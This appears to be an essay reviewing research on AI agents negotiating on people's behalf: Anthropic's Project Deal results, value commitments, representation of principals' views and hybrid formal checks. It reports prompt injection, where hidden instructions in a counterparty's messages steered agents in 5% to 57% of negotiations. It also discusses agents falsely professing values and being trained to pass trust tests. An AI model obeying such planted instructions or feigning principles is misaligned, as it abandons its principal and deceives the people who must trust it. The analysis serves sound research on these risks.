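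Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) gave 69 of the company's employees agents that bought and sold belongings for them. Each person had a $100 budget, and Claude, Anthropic's model, briefly interviewed them about what they wanted. In two of the four parallel markets, participants were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as their agent.

People with the weaker agent got worse deals. On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less, in a market with a median price of $12. Opus users also completed about two more deals each. A broken folding bicycle sold for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku. In the simulated sales of *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), buyers whose agent was weaker than the seller's likewise paid about 2% more than buyers whose agent matched it.

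The employees mostly didn't notice a difference between Opus and Haiku deals. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means fair to both sides, they gave Opus deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be chance. The participants were colleagues trading cheap items, so they may have had little reason to look closely.

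A loss would probably be even harder to notice in a negotiation over norms. The owner of the bicycle can look up what similar bicycles cost, but a patient whose agent traded away the consent requirement has no market price to check.

Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference in Anthropic's experiment. Sellers who gave this instruction got about $6 more per item, but almost all of this came from the higher asking prices they had stated in their interviews. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) cites an experiment by Imas and co-authors in which results still varied substantially between people even though agents negotiated for them. The two findings are compatible if agents are better at conveying what people want than at following instructions about how to argue for it.

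*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses two remedies that others have suggested: a basic agent for everyone, and credentials that let agents deal only with others of similar ability. It also points out that agents could reduce other inequalities, such as the power of online platforms over their users.

The hospital could give every party the same model, which would remove the gap in ability, but the agents might then all overlook the same objection. Using different models would avoid this, but one of them might win most of the arguments. It might work better to give every party an equally capable agent for bargaining, then have a different model check the draft for problems.

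### Promising to hold a value

Edelman and colleagues propose that agents make commitments to each other in terms of values. Programs can also build trust by revealing their utility functions or source code. A commitment to a value could cover more, because the other side learns from it which outcomes an agent cares about and which norms it will follow in situations nobody has discussed. For example, an agency's agent negotiating with a hospital's agent might commit to protecting what patients tell their physicians in confidence. The commitment would apply to genetic data or voice recordings without another round of negotiation, and the hospital's agent could look for norms that serve both this value and its own values.

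To negotiate norms based on values, agents need those values described with more structure than a slogan. Edelman and colleagues call for "thick" models of value, which record what a value is about, why it matters and how it relates to other values. They also propose that agents judge an agreement by whether they could justify it to every party. They haven't built such a system, and they say it is an open question how to stop agents from falsely claiming to be principled.

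This is a serious gap because a language model can easily profess any value convincingly. A broken norm is much easier to detect than an insincere value. Whether an officer opened a file without a case is a matter of fact, but people can argue indefinitely about whether the agency respected confidentiality. Before trusting the agency's agent, the hospital could test it on thousands of hypothetical cases, which it couldn't do with a human negotiator, but a dishonest agency could train its agent to pass the test.

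Even a sincere commitment might not last. If one sentence can raise agents' acceptance of their own expulsion from 2.5% to 91%, the agency can change its agent's apparent principles overnight by editing the agent's instructions. It seems safer to use stated values to find good norms during the negotiation, and to rely on the norms and their sanctions afterwards.

### Whose values the agent argues for

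An agent may argue fluently for values that are closer to those it learned in training than to its principal's. The experiment on justice shows this risk most clearly, because the choice of model changed which principle the groups favoured. The utilitarian agent that did worse than a prioritarian one on the utilitarian measure may be another case. A patient who reads a well-written argument for privacy could easily assume that it expresses her own idea of privacy.

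Agents can also be too easy to steer. In Liu's tests, when the other side hid instructions in its messages, models obeyed them in 5% to 57% of negotiations. An agent that drops its principal's position because of such an instruction represents the principal no better than one that never adopted the position.

None of these experiments directly measures how well an agent represents someone's moral views. Liu's principals have limits and secrets but no views on justice, and the agents in the justice experiment don't represent anyone. A better test would recruit patients who rank privacy, safety and security differently, give each an agent, and later show them the arguments and decisions of several agents without names. If patients couldn't recognise their own agents, the agents would probably be representing an average patient invented by the model.

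### Letting a formal method keep the record

A language model doesn't have to do the whole job. It could interview a patient and translate her answers into the kind of entries that *Nova* uses, such as this one, which means that records without names are better for privacy than records with names:

`pref(nameless_records, named_records, privacy)`

She would confirm or correct each entry in plain words. During the negotiation, the model could think of new norms and write them in the five-part form:

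`a(government_officer, hospital_administration, case, access_nameless_records)`

A conventional program would then score each norm against her record, reject any that fell below her minimum and log the reasons. The agent could still propose norms that nobody had listed, but she or an auditor could inspect the score of every offer.

Rehm's agents debate in words, but their laws are programs, and a checker rejects any law that breaks the rules of the simulation. A similar checker would have caught the agents that allocated 53 units of a medicine when only 45 were available. Liu's software detects most breaches of duty from the negotiation log, without using another model as a judge. Niranjani and colleagues suggest having a search program find the initial rules and letting the agents amend them as conditions change.

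Liu added a software guard to one model, but it didn't raise the success rate substantially. One likely reason is that a guard can block a bad deal but can't find a good one. Rehm's previews accurately described a law's immediate effects but left out its later ones, and the voters responded to the effects they were shown. A formal record should therefore show what a norm does once its condition is met, as well as on the first day.

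Translation is probably the least reliable step. If the model records the physicians' meaning of "patient safety" instead of hers, the program will calculate every later score from the wrong entry. Careful interviews can reduce this risk. Edelman and colleagues describe a method by Klingefjord and co-authors in which a language model asks people what they pay attention to when they make a difficult choice, to get something more specific than a slogan. Participants then judge which values are wiser in which situations. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% considered the process and its result fair, even if their own value hadn't won.

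That study was about how a chatbot should answer difficult questions, so it doesn't show that people would recognise their values in a bargaining agent's record. The hybrid also restores only some of what *Nova* offers, because the score explains why the program accepted a norm but not why the model proposed that norm rather than one the patient would have liked better.
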